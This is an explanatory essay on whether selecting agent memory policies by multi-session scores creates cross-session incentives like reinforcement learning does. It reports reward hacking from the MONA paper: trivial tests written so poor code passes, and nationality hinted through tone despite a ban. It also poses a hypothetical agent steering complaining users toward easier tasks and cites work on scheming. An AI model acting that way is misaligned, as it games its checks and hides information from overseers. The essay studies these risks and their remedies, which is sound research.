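# Selecting memory-management prompts and architectures by multi-session benchmark performance

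## Memory policies, multi-session scores and outer loops

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or answering a user, and reading the results before it acts again. Many agents also keep notes, because the model itself retains nothing between conversations. Developers have mostly decided by hand what goes into the notes and when the agent should read them, but they increasingly leave this to automated search. A program tries many sets of note-keeping rules, runs an agent under each set through a series of conversations, and keeps the rules under which the agent later does best. This procedure does not reward individual notes, so it is unclear whether it makes an agent adjust its present behaviour to suit future conversations in the way that training on future reward would.

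### How a model without memory gets one

A language model computes its reply from its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and the text in the request. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat application therefore continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one, up to a maximum length (the context window) that covers the model's input and output. A *session* is one bounded interaction, after which the model keeps only what is in its memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide to the company's agent platform, likewise explains that each session begins with a fresh context and that any state the agent built up disappears at the end.

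Length and cost limit how long an agent can keep resending its whole history. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the computing load that such agents create, estimates that the computation needed to process the prompt grows with the square of the history's length. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on questions about long conversations. With the whole history in the prompt, the model answered 80.87% of questions correctly, at $12.54 per 1,000 questions. With only the messages most similar to the question, it answered 51.19% correctly, at $0.25 per 1,000. A good memory system has to improve on this tradeoff between accuracy and price.

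The *memory store* is the text, database or index that carries information from one session to later ones. On Anthropic's platform it is a directory of text files, which the agent handles with its ordinary file tools. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a related product in which the model issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the developer's application carries them out. A *memory write* adds, changes or deletes an entry in the store.

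Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, condenses the arrangement into two equations. Without the terms for goals and feedback, they are

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t)), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which chooses an action $a_t$ from the current input $x_t$ and what the reading procedure $R$ retrieves from the store $M_t$. The procedure $U$ then updates the store, and it may add, merge or delete entries and resolve contradictions. Each write changes $M$ and so affects what the agent does later. Du notes that one bad write can therefore spoil the store for many steps.

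The procedures $R$ and $U$ make up most of the *memory policy*, which consists of the prompts, code and settings that determine what the agent writes, how it is stored and what the agent reads back. Some of the policy is in plain English. Anthropic's memory tool automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might reset at any moment. A developer can add a sentence that restricts the notes to one topic. Other parts are rules in code, such as "summarize every ten turns" or "delete records older than a month", or numbers, such as how many entries to fetch.

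Anthropic already instructs the agent to write notes that benefit later sessions, which is unobjectionable because that is what a memory is for. The interesting cases are those where no person decided which future benefits the notes should serve.

### One fact through five sessions

Suppose a user asks an agent in session 1 to help plan an office lunch and mentions in passing that she is allergic to nuts. The agent saves "User is allergic to nuts" to its memory store. Sessions 2, 3 and 4 add entries about a tax letter, a broken bicycle and a holiday. In session 5 she asks for a cake recipe. The agent searches the store, finds the line about nuts and adds it to the prompt with her request, and the model proposes a lemon cake without almonds.

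Ding and colleagues divide the work of a memory system into building the store, retrieving from it, composing the retrieved material into a context, and answering. The nut allergy can be lost at any of these stages. A policy that restricts notes to the current task may never save it. A routine that condenses the store may reduce the allergy to "has some dietary preferences"; Du calls this gradual loss of rare but important detail summarization drift. Du also observes that the user's latest message often makes a poor search query, so the search in session 5 may look for entries about cake and return a note on a birthday party. Even with the right line in its context, the model may still suggest marzipan.

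Saving the line to memory in session 1 took a little time and money and did not improve that session's lunch plan. It helped only four sessions later. A developer who graded only the first session would have a slight reason to prefer an agent that does not make such writes.

### Two ways to improve the policy

One remedy is to change the model through reinforcement learning, in which the developer lets the agent act, computes a reward, and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high reward more probable. If the reward from session 5 counts towards the actions of session 1, the adjustment directly makes the model more likely to write lines like the one about nuts in similar situations. Du describes one such system, Agentic Memory, whose developers trained a model to store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard entries.

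The other remedy keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the system around them. An engineer can make these changes by hand, but several recent projects automate them. Ding and colleagues search over entire memory programs, starting from seeds as simple as a program that stores nothing. *EvolveMem* (2026) describes a search over memory configurations in which a language model diagnoses the failures. *AutoMem* (2026) searches for good combinations of four modules, which encode, store, retrieve and manage information.

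These searches have two nested loops. In the *inner loop*, the agent runs through its sessions under one fixed memory policy, filling its memory store as it goes. The *outer loop* scores whole memory policies, keeps the better ones and proposes new ones.

In a small hypothetical search, an engineer writes 50 fictitious users with five sessions each. Each user's request in session 5 depends on something the user mentioned in passing in session 1. Policy A contains the instruction "save what you need to finish the current task", and policy B contains "save lasting facts about the user". The engineer runs the agent through all 250 sessions under A, empties the memory store, runs the same 250 under B, and then grades the final answers. The agent gets 20 of the 50 right under A and 35 under B. The *multi-session score*, a single number for performance that depends on what the agent stored in earlier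 sessions, is 40% for A and 70% for B, so the engineer keeps B.

A *reflector*, a language model that reads a candidate's failures and proposes the next edit, now reviews the 15 users whom the agent failed under B. It finds several cases where the search missed the right entry in the store, so it adds a rule to look for health facts before answering any request about food. The agent then runs through the same 250 sessions under the new policy, C.

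Real searches follow the same pattern but are more elaborate. *MemEvolve* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from one hand-made memory design. In each of three rounds, every candidate begins with an empty store and works through 60 tasks, and the outer loop ranks the candidates on task success, cost and delay. It keeps the best one, and a model inspects the records of that candidate's runs for faults in any of the four modules. Three redesigned variants then enter the next round. Ding and colleagues keep every candidate in an archive, so that a later proposal can return to an abandoned idea. In their search, a second language model marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the average within each conversation history and then across histories. They hold the answering model and its prompt constant, so that the candidates differ only in their memory programs.

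The line about nuts is never scored on its own. Only the policy is scored, after hundreds of sessions, and the line affects that score indirectly. The policy made the agent likely to save the line, the saved line improved an answer, and the better answer raised the average that decided which policy was kept. *AutoMem* describes this process as inefficient because each candidate needs a full run of the agent and yields little signal that the search can reuse. The reflector can produce feedback on a particular write, for example that the agent should have saved the allergy in session 1. But that feedback only guides the next draft of the policy, which is still judged by its total score.

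*Cross-session pressure* is the tendency of an optimization process to favour behaviour in the current session because of its effect on later ones. In the invented search, B won because of what happened in session 5, so the outer loop put this pressure on the agent's behaviour in session 1. It is harder to say how strong the pressure was and which behaviours it affected.

### Why some designers want short-sighted training

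Pressure towards saving a user's allergies is welcome. The worry is about plans that stretch over time and that the people in charge do not understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a small example in which a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with reward from the second, taught the model to write correct but trivial tests so that poor code would pass. Writing these tests looked harmless by itself, and it earned reward only because it made the second step easier to pass.

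Their solution relies on *myopic training*, in which each action is rewarded only for its immediate results. An ordinary learner picks the action that maximizes its reward now plus the discounted sum of all later rewards, while a myopic learner maximizes only its reward now. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic learner has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary one has an incentive to control them all. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds approval for steps that look sensible for the future. They admit that the agent will also miss brilliant strategies that no overseer would have foreseen.

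The same reasoning applies to sessions as well as steps. A designer might reward an agent only for what it achieves within each session, hoping that this will give it no incentive to influence later ones. If the designer then tries twenty memory prompts and ships the one with the best results over many sessions, the selection rewards performance across sessions even though the training did not.

If the score is the average rating that users give in later sessions, a policy could do well by having the agent record which users complain when a task goes badly and then steer them towards easier requests. This behavior would not look wrong in any single session.

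An experiment in *MONA* gives this worry some empirical support. One variant kept the short-sighted training but computed the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and scoring the outcome. The task was to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, which by design predicted the correct decision. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on the hints. A signal that depended on later outcomes therefore restored the behaviour that short-sighted training was meant to remove. A multi-session score also depends on later outcomes, but it is used to choose a prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues tested only signals used to update weights.

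Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of how AI systems might come to deceive their trainers, has useful terms for the mismatch. The *intuitive episode* is the stretch of activity that designers naturally treat as one unit. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch over which training actually pressures the model to do well. Designers can set the intuitive episode themselves, but they can identify the incentivized episode only by examining the training process.

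### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "incentive". Its example is a news recommender that could improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. For example, if handing out free samples costs a bakery a little today but brings customers back next month, the incentive is present even if the owner has never considered it.

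An incentive is *revealed* if the learning process can find the behaviour it rewards. Krueger and colleagues define this more strictly, requiring that the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. For example, if a chain judges each branch manager by the day's takings, every day with free samples looks slightly worse than a day without, and the benefit of samples stays hidden. If head office also compares the branches once a year and copies the habits of the most profitable one, that benefit can come to light, even though the managers' daily targets haven't changed.

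It is *pursued* if the learner acts on it, which in the bakery means putting a plate of samples on the counter. Head office may run its yearly comparison for a decade without this happening, because no branch ever tried samples or because a new railway station obscured their effect.

Krueger and colleagues report toy experiments in which adding an outer loop revealed an incentive that a short-sighted learner had ignored, even though the performance measure stayed the same. In the nut allergy example, the incentive to save the line exists as soon as the answer in session 5 counts toward performance. Training that rewards each session separately hides this incentive, but selecting on session 5 may reveal it.

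Inspecting the memory store can reveal whether an agent saves information that helps in later sessions, but not its reason for doing so. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour may still occur when the incentive for it is hidden. A language model may save an allergy because its instructions encourage note-taking, or because people who take notes about other people generally do. A store full of useful facts is therefore weak evidence of cross-session pressure. Better evidence would come from comparing the same model under a policy selected for its scores on later sessions and under one selected for its scores on single sessions.

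### Objective, strength and the thing changed

The claim that searching over memory policies "amounts to" training on a multi-session reward may mean that the two procedures have the same objective, so that any behaviour that raises one total also raises the other. Whether they do is largely a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on how well either procedure works.

It may also concern the strength of the search. The search in *MemEvolve* produced nine new designs, three in each of three rounds, and ranked a few candidates at the end of each round. It looks weak next to reinforcement learning, which can adjust a very large number of weights after every batch of experience. A short search can still greatly change what an agent writes, because the designs come from a language model that has read the failures. Such a model may well think of saving health facts at the first attempt,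 before any selection, so much of the change may come from its general knowledge of what notes are good for.

Finally, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, while a search over policies changes only the text and code around it. Habits learned through reinforcement learning may persist when the developer disconnects the memory store or uses the model for something else. If the developer deletes a rule about health facts, however, the agent goes back to its former behaviour. A reviewer can also read the rule, unlike a change in the weights, although it may be hard to tell from reading a long memory program what it will do over many sessions. This difference limits what the toy experiments of Krueger and colleagues can establish about memory prompts, because their outer loop also changed the learners' weights. It used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel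 and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best, including their weights.

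## What theory says about selecting on a multi-session score

Simple algebra is enough to determine whether a search over memory policies has the same objective as training on a multi-session reward. How strongly the search optimizes its objective is harder to determine, because it depends on the number of candidates, the noise in their scores and the model that proposes them.

### The score as a function of the memory policy

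Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $\phi$ for the memory policy and $r_k$ for the score that the agent earns in session $k$ of a run with $K$ sessions. The multi-session score is

$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_K\,],$$

where the average covers the users, their requests and the random choices that a language model makes when it generates text. The score in session 2 depends on what is in the store by then, the store depends on the writes in session 1, and those writes depend on both $\theta$ and $\phi$. Reinforcement learning raises $J$ by changing $\theta$ while $\phi$ stays fixed. The outer loop raises $J$ by changing $\phi$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. If a habit of writing raises $J$, it counts as an improvement under both procedures, provided that they use the same sessions and weigh them in the same way.

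However, the two procedures choose from different sets of behaviours. A search over policies can reach only what the fixed model will do under some text or code, while reinforcement learning can reach only what some set of weights will do under the fixed policy. They may therefore arrive at different behaviours even when optimising the same $J$.

A two-session example makes the rest of the argument concrete. In session 1 the agent writes a certain note with probability $p$. Writing it costs 0.1 of the session 1 score, say because the agent spends time on it, and lifts the session 2 score from 0.4 to 0.8. If $b$ is the session 1 score without the note, then

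$$J(p)=(b-0.1p)+(0.4+0.4p)=b+0.4+0.3p.$$

The total score rises by 0.3 for each unit of $p$, while the session 1 score on its own falls by 0.1.

### Credit for one write

A learner does not have this formula and must estimate the slope from sample runs. The standard way is a policy gradient, and its simplest version is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let $P_\theta(h)$ be the probability of a complete run $h$ and $G(h)$ the sum of its session scores, so that $J=\sum_h P_\theta(h)\,G(h)$. Because $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, differentiating gives

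$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G(h)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(h)\,].$$

The probability of a run is a product of many factors. Some are the probabilities of the model's own actions, and the others belong to the users, the retrieval code and the procedure that updates the store. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the factors that do not contain the weights drop out when one differentiates:

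$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G(h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\Big].$$

Every action $a_t$ thus becomes more or less likely in proportion to the score of the whole run. An action cannot influence scores from before it happened, so those terms average to zero and can be dropped. An action in session $j$ is then credited with $r_j+r_{j+1}+\dots+r_K$, which for a write in session 1 includes the scores of all later sessions.

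A designer who wants myopic training replaces this sum with $r_j$ alone, which cuts the reward at the session boundary. In the example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ when the agent writes the note and $-1/(1-p)$ when it does not. With the full sum, the average update is

$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\,(b-0.1+0.8)-(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\,(b+0.4)=0.3.$$

With the cut, the update is $(b-0.1)-b=-0.1$, so the agent learns to stop writing the note even though it would raise later reward by 0.4. A common compromise multiplies the reward of each later session by a discount factor $\gamma$. The update is then $-0.1+0.4\gamma$, which is positive only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25.

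In any single run, the useful note and an irrelevant remark about the weather receive the same credit. Only averaging over many runs, some with the note and some without, distinguishes them.

### Selection without credit

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for what happens when no individual act receives any credit and only whole organisms survive or fail. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. Here the population is a set of candidate memory policies, and the trait $z_i$ of candidate $i$ is its probability of writing the note. Let its fitness $W_i$ be its expected number of copies in the next round, and let $\Delta z_i$ be any change that an edit makes to the trait on the way. The new average is

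$$\frac{\sum_i W_i\,(z_i+\Delta z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ and using the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(W,z)=\overline{Wz}-\bar W\,\bar z$, gives

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,z)}{\bar W}+\frac{\overline{W\,\Delta z}}{\bar W}.$$

The first term, the effect of selection, covers change caused by some candidates becoming more common than others. *Price's equation made clear*, an explanation of the formula for biologists, groups all other change under "transmission", and the reflector's edits belong there.

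Suppose that fitness is proportional to the multi-session score. The selection term then splits into one covariance for each session:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W,z)\;\propto\;\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,z)+\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,z)+\dots+\mathrm{Cov}(r_K,z).$$

Reward from later sessions affects selection through $\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,z)$ and the terms after it. The outer loop doesn't track which note helped which answer, but note-writing spreads if candidates that write more notes in session 1 also tend to do better in session 2.

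Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects this to gradients. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. As the candidates become more alike, that slope approaches the ordinary gradient. Selection thus moves the average trait in the direction that raises the score, and moves it faster when the candidates differ more. If every candidate writes the note with the same probability, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change that probability.

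Frank also stresses that the equation only divides a change into parts and has no empirical content. It therefore holds for prompts and programs as well as for finches, but it can't be used to separate cause from coincidence. If the candidates that write the most notes also happen to have the best search function, the average amount of writing will rise even if the extra notes are useless.

### Five candidates and two scores

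The example takes its settings from *M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search over memory programs written in Python. In each of 20 rounds, the search draws one program from a pool with probability proportional to $\exp(J_i/\tau)$, and a language model edits that program to produce a new one. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.15, determines how strongly this softmax draw favours high scores.

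Suppose five candidates write the note with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The base score $b$ cancels, so only the differences between candidates matter.

| Probability of writing the note | Total score, relative to never writing | Chance of being drawn on the total score | Session 1 score, relative to never writing | Chance of being drawn on the session 1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 27.2% |
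| 0.25 | +0.075 | 9.6% | −0.025 | 23.0% |
| 0.5 | +0.150 | 15.8% | −0.050 | 19.5% |
| 0.75 | +0.225 | 26.0% | −0.075 | 16.5% |
| 1 | +0.300 | 42.9% | −0.100 | 13.9% |

Before selection, the average probability of writing is 0.50. It is about 0.73 among programs selected on the total score and about 0.42 among those selected on the session 1 score. The Price equation gives the same shifts of +0.23 and −0.08. Frank's approximation gives similar values with much less calculation. The variance of the five probabilities is 0.125, so the shift should be near $0.125\times0.3/0.15=0.25$ on the total score and $0.125\times(-0.1)/0.15=-0.08$ on the session 1 score. The policy gradient followed the same slopes, +0.3 and −0.1, although here no write received any credit.

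The size of the shift depends on details unrelated to the note's value. If the designer averages the two sessions instead of adding them, all the differences halve, and the average probability reaches only 0.62. Averaging over 50 sessions would dilute the benefit of a single note much further unless the designer lowered the temperature to match. The shift also depends on whether old candidates stay in the pool. The M★ search keeps its earlier programs and adds one new program per round, so after one round without edits the average over the whole pool would rise only from 0.50 to 0.54. However, the search finally returns the program with the best score, which in this example always writes the note.

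### When evolutionary search follows the gradient

Two formal results show that certain evolutionary searches over neural network weights perform gradient ascent, at least on average.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots without backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients. Their algorithm adds random noise to all the weights, runs a complete episode with the altered network and records the total return. After many such trials it moves the weights towards the noise that did well. If $F$ is the return, $\epsilon$ a vector of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, then

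$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon].$$

The right-hand side uses only total returns. The left-hand side is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of $F$, whose value at each point is an average of $F$ around that point. In the two-session example, with $p$ as the only parameter, the formula gives 0.3 if $F$ is the total score and −0.1 if $F$ is the session 1 score.

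Salimans and colleagues compare evolution strategies with the policy gradient. Both multiply a return by the gradient of a log-probability, but the policy gradient adds randomness to the actions and evolution strategies add it to the parameters. The policy-gradient estimate contains one random term for every action, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the length of the run, whereas the variance of the evolutionary estimate does not depend on length. Discounting shortens the effective run and reduces the variance, but it biases the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. Memory writes are supposed to have such effects, so scoring whole policies has an advantage here. However, Salimans and colleagues needed between three and ten times as much data to match an established policy-gradient method on most Atari games.

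The other result concerns a search with a single candidate. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a program that adds a small random number, with variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight of a network and measures the change $\Delta U$ in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower. The program keeps the new weights if the loss has fallen. If the loss has risen, it keeps them with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the rule is. In the limit of very small changes, the weights follow

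$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U+\text{noise}.$$

This is gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. A stricter program that never accepts a higher loss moves in the same direction, but its step length does not depend on the steepness of the slope. If the loss is the negative of the multi-session score, a procedure that only accepts or rejects changes will drift towards writes that help later.

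Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine curve. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs followed the path of gradient descent, and the same held approximately for a deeper network with 7,489 weights. At one setting with a finite $\beta$, however, the individual runs bore little resemblance to the gradient path. The proof assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the weights and that the changes to the weights are tiny. With larger changes, the search may still learn, but it follows different dynamics. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

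### Edits to text and code

Neither theorem covers a search over prompts or programs. Weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but text has no equivalent of a very small $\sigma$. Adding the single word "never" before "save health facts" reverses the policy, while completely rewording the same rule may change nothing. Both proofs also assume random changes that are equally likely to go in either direction, whereas the edits a language model proposes favor some directions over others. An agent that samples its answers will also score differently when it runs twice under the same policy, so the loss is not a fixed function. Finally, a developer usually runs such a search once, so the average of 1,000 runs is a weak guide to the result they will get.

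Two statements do carry over. The Price equation makes no assumption about what the candidates are. The softmax draw also has an exact interpretation for any fixed set of candidates, because the probabilities $q_i\propto\exp(J_i/\tau)$ are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_i q_i J_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\ln q_i.$$

The first sum is the expected multi-session score, and the second part is a bonus for spreading probability over many candidates. Drawing parents by softmax therefore optimizes the multi-session score directly, with an added preference for variety.

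A developer could also restore a true gradient in the space of programs by training the reflector's weights on the scores of its proposals. The log-probability formula works for any distribution with adjustable parameters, including the reflector's distribution over programs, so this training would be a policy gradient in which each action is a whole memory program. The M★ search does not train the model that edits its programs. Between rounds, only the pool and the material that the model reads change.

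For text and code, the algebra supports the claim that selection and reinforcement learning share an objective, but it gives no reason to expect them to follow the same path or apply equally strong optimization pressure.

### How much a score can teach

Naming one of 20 candidates takes $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, so picking the best one supplies at most that much information about what the score rewards. That is enough to settle four yes/no features of a policy, but only if the candidates include all 16 combinations. A softmax draw supplies less. In the five-candidate example, picking the best would supply up to 2.3 bits, while a draw at temperature 0.15 supplies about 0.3.

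Testing 20 candidates on 50 yes/no questions each produces 1,000 results. Selection reduces these to 20 totals and picks one candidate. A policy gradient applied to the same runs would also use the variation within each candidate, because some runs of the same policy contained a given note and others did not.

Repeated selection adds information, but slowly. The M★ search starts from 3 programs and draws a parent in each of 20 rounds, from a pool that grows to at most 22 programs by the last round. Those draws and the final pick together could supply at most about 73 bits, even if each followed the scores strictly. The best program that the search found for questions about long conversations has 425 lines, so selection cannot have specified most of it. Nearly all of it must come from the editing model's prior knowledge of programming and note-keeping, and from the failed cases and earlier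 scores in the model's input.

Noise reduces the information further. If a candidate answers about half of its questions correctly, the standard error of its score on 50 questions is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}\approx0.07$. Neighbouring candidates in the table differ by about the same amount, 0.075, in total score. If 20 candidates were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the winner would on average score about 0.13 above its real level. Pan and colleagues score each program on a fixed set of 32 to 60 items. Using the same items for every program removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but the agent's answers still vary randomly. When they repeated the whole search five times on the conversation questions, final scores on unseen questions averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

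The effect of the note in the example is still detectable with an error of 0.07. With independent errors of that size, one round of selection on the total score would shift the average by 0.23, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 from noise. Rarer benefits are harder to detect. A habit that matters in only 2% of questions, and raises the success rate on those from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise the overall score by 0.008. If a search tested two candidates on separate sets of questions, it would need more than 30,000 questions for each to detect that difference at two standard errors. Testing both on the same questions would greatly reduce that number, though probably not to 50. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present in the score, and a process with unlimited experience would reveal it, but a short search has little chance of pursuing it based on the score alone.

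### Blame without a gradient

The reflector arrives at such habits differently. When it traces the marzipan in session 5 to an allergy that the agent did not save in session 1, it informally attributes the error to a single missing write. This may be wrong, because the allergy may have been in the store and the search function may have missed it. Unlike the policy gradient, such judgments are not guaranteed to be right on average.

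Informal blame also has an advantage over the policy gradient, because a reflector can propose a kind of note that no candidate has ever written. The policy gradient can strengthen only behaviour that occurs in the sample runs, and it is small when that behaviour is rare. Learners usually adjust a number $u$ that a squashing function turns into a probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and the gradient with respect to $u$ is $0.3\,p(1-p)$. For an agent that writes the note once in a hundred runs, this is about 0.003.

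These edits appear in the second term of the Price equation, and they may matter more than selection. Suppose that after each draw in the five-candidate example, a reflector raises the new program's probability of writing by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. With selection on the total score, the average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.84, compared with 0.73 without the edits. With selection on the session 1 score, it rises to 0.59, whereas selection alone would lower it to 0.42. In the second case, session 2 still raises the average through the reflector's feedback, even though it doesn't count towards the score.

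This could happen in practice, because some searches separate the two channels. The M★ search scores each program on a fixed set of questions, while the editing model reads failures from a changing set of five. A designer could confine the fixed set to one session and forget to do the same for the changing set.

### Whether the outer loop lengthens the incentivized episode

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* defines the incentivized episode as the period over which training actually pressures a model. Its section *Two concepts of an "episode"* introduces the term and gives a causal test for the episode's length. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, because no update can depend on consequences that come later. It may be much shorter. An agent trained with reward cut at the session boundary should have an incentivized episode of one session, whatever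 its designers call an episode.

Carlsmith is not entirely sure that such a cut works. A session may go unusually well because of something the agent did in an earlier one, and he wonders whether the update would then reinforce the policy that led to the good session. With REINFORCE, this does not happen on average. The part of the session 2 score that comes from an old note is the same whatever the agent does in session 2, so its product with the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. It adds noise to the update but does not bias it. Other learning rules lack this property, and Carlsmith cites an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent trained with one of them learned to sacrifice present reward.

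Carlsmith also says that outer loops can create pressure across episodes. In his example, a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, with training along the way, and keeps the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could give up reward in early games to do better in the last one would have some advantage. He adds that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. He considers "grad student descent", in which researchers try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work, weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme. Trying twenty memory prompts by hand and shipping the best is a similar process.

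An outer loop over memory policies lengthens the incentivized episode of the agent, meaning the model together with its memory policy, but not that of the model itself. Carlsmith's definition refers to gradients applied to the model, and the search applies none, so the model's incentivized episode remains whatever its original training made it. In a five-session benchmark, however, the selected policy text depends causally on what happened in session 5. The agent's incentivized episode therefore extends from the write to the end of that session, provided that the search empties the store before it tests the next candidate. Selection doesn't act on what a write would do in a sixth session.

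A reflector complicates this because it may add a rule that it expects to help in a later session that nobody has run. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which a supervisor immediately rewards an action for its foreseen consequences. He leaves this case out of the definition but notes that it could produce agents with long horizons. A commenter on his text thought the whole concept was confused. For memory policies, at least, a definition based on gradients is awkward because selection pressure continues long after the gradients stop.

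### What removes the pressure

In the Price equation, the cross-session pressure that selection creates is the covariance between what a candidate writes now and its later scores. A designer can bring this covariance to zero in several ways.

The most direct remedy is to score only a single session. In the example, selection then favours candidates that do not write the note, because nothing offsets the 0.1 penalty for writing it.

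Another way is to stop a candidate's notes from reaching the scored sessions. The designer can empty the store between sessions, or give every candidate the same ready-made store at the start of session 2. With a ready-made store, selection still improves how the agent reads and uses notes, but the agent's own writing does not affect its score. A single store shared by all candidates has a similar effect. The shared notes raise session 2 scores equally for candidates that wrote and candidates that did not, so this benefit has zero covariance with writing. Krueger and colleagues use this principle in a countermeasure they call context swapping.

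These measures work only if the store is the only connection between sessions. An agent might also leave files in a shared folder, or ask the user to paste a summary into the next conversation. Selection can act on effects carried from session 1 to session 2 in these ways as readily as on those carried through the store. The designer also needs to keep failures from later sessions away from the reflector, because its edits can reintroduce what the score leaves out.

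## Toy experiments in which selection changed a short-sighted learner

According to the algebra, an outer loop can spread a behaviour that short-sighted training would remove. Krueger and colleagues built small environments to test this. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Snow would shift the inputs of a crash predictor trained on summer data, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause it. A good collision alarm causes a harmless auto-induced shift, because drivers who hear it crash less often. The shift is a problem when a system improves its score by making its task easier, like the news recommender that drives away unpredictable readers. A memory write also fits the definition, since a note changes the input that the agent receives in a later session.

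An earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, argued that adding an outer loop to online training can create this kind of incentive. The 2020 paper added cleaner tests and controls.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues designed two unit tests for learning algorithms, each a small check of a single property. In both, a learner can do well in the intended way or give up something now to make its own next step easier. It passes if it ignores the next step.

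One test is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two numbers, a steady target and a switchable target, at each step without any input. The steady target comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The switchable target also has mean 0, but its variance is either $\sigma^2$ or zero, depending on a hidden state. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both targets is 0. However, if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the steady target, the switchable target will be exactly 0 at the next step.

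A worse guess now therefore makes a later target easier to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and reduces it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step, so the habit lowers the long-run loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25. The basic learner never develops this habit because it stores its two guesses as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent on the current error, which pulls both towards 0.

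The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own action from the previous step. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

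At every step, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating involves the same tradeoff as writing the note in the two-session example, which lost 0.1 in session 1 and gained 0.4 in session 2.

Krueger and colleagues trained an agent that cannot see its previous action and whose policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. They used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so the agent should learn to defect. Defecting counts as passing, because the test checks whether training meant to be short-sighted really is.

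### Adding population-based training

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then placed the same learners inside population-based training, with the same losses and rewards. After every interval of $T$ steps, the outer loop ranks the learners only by their loss or reward at the last step, so the score does not add up results over time. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters and learning rates, then randomly perturbs every learner's learning rate before training continues.

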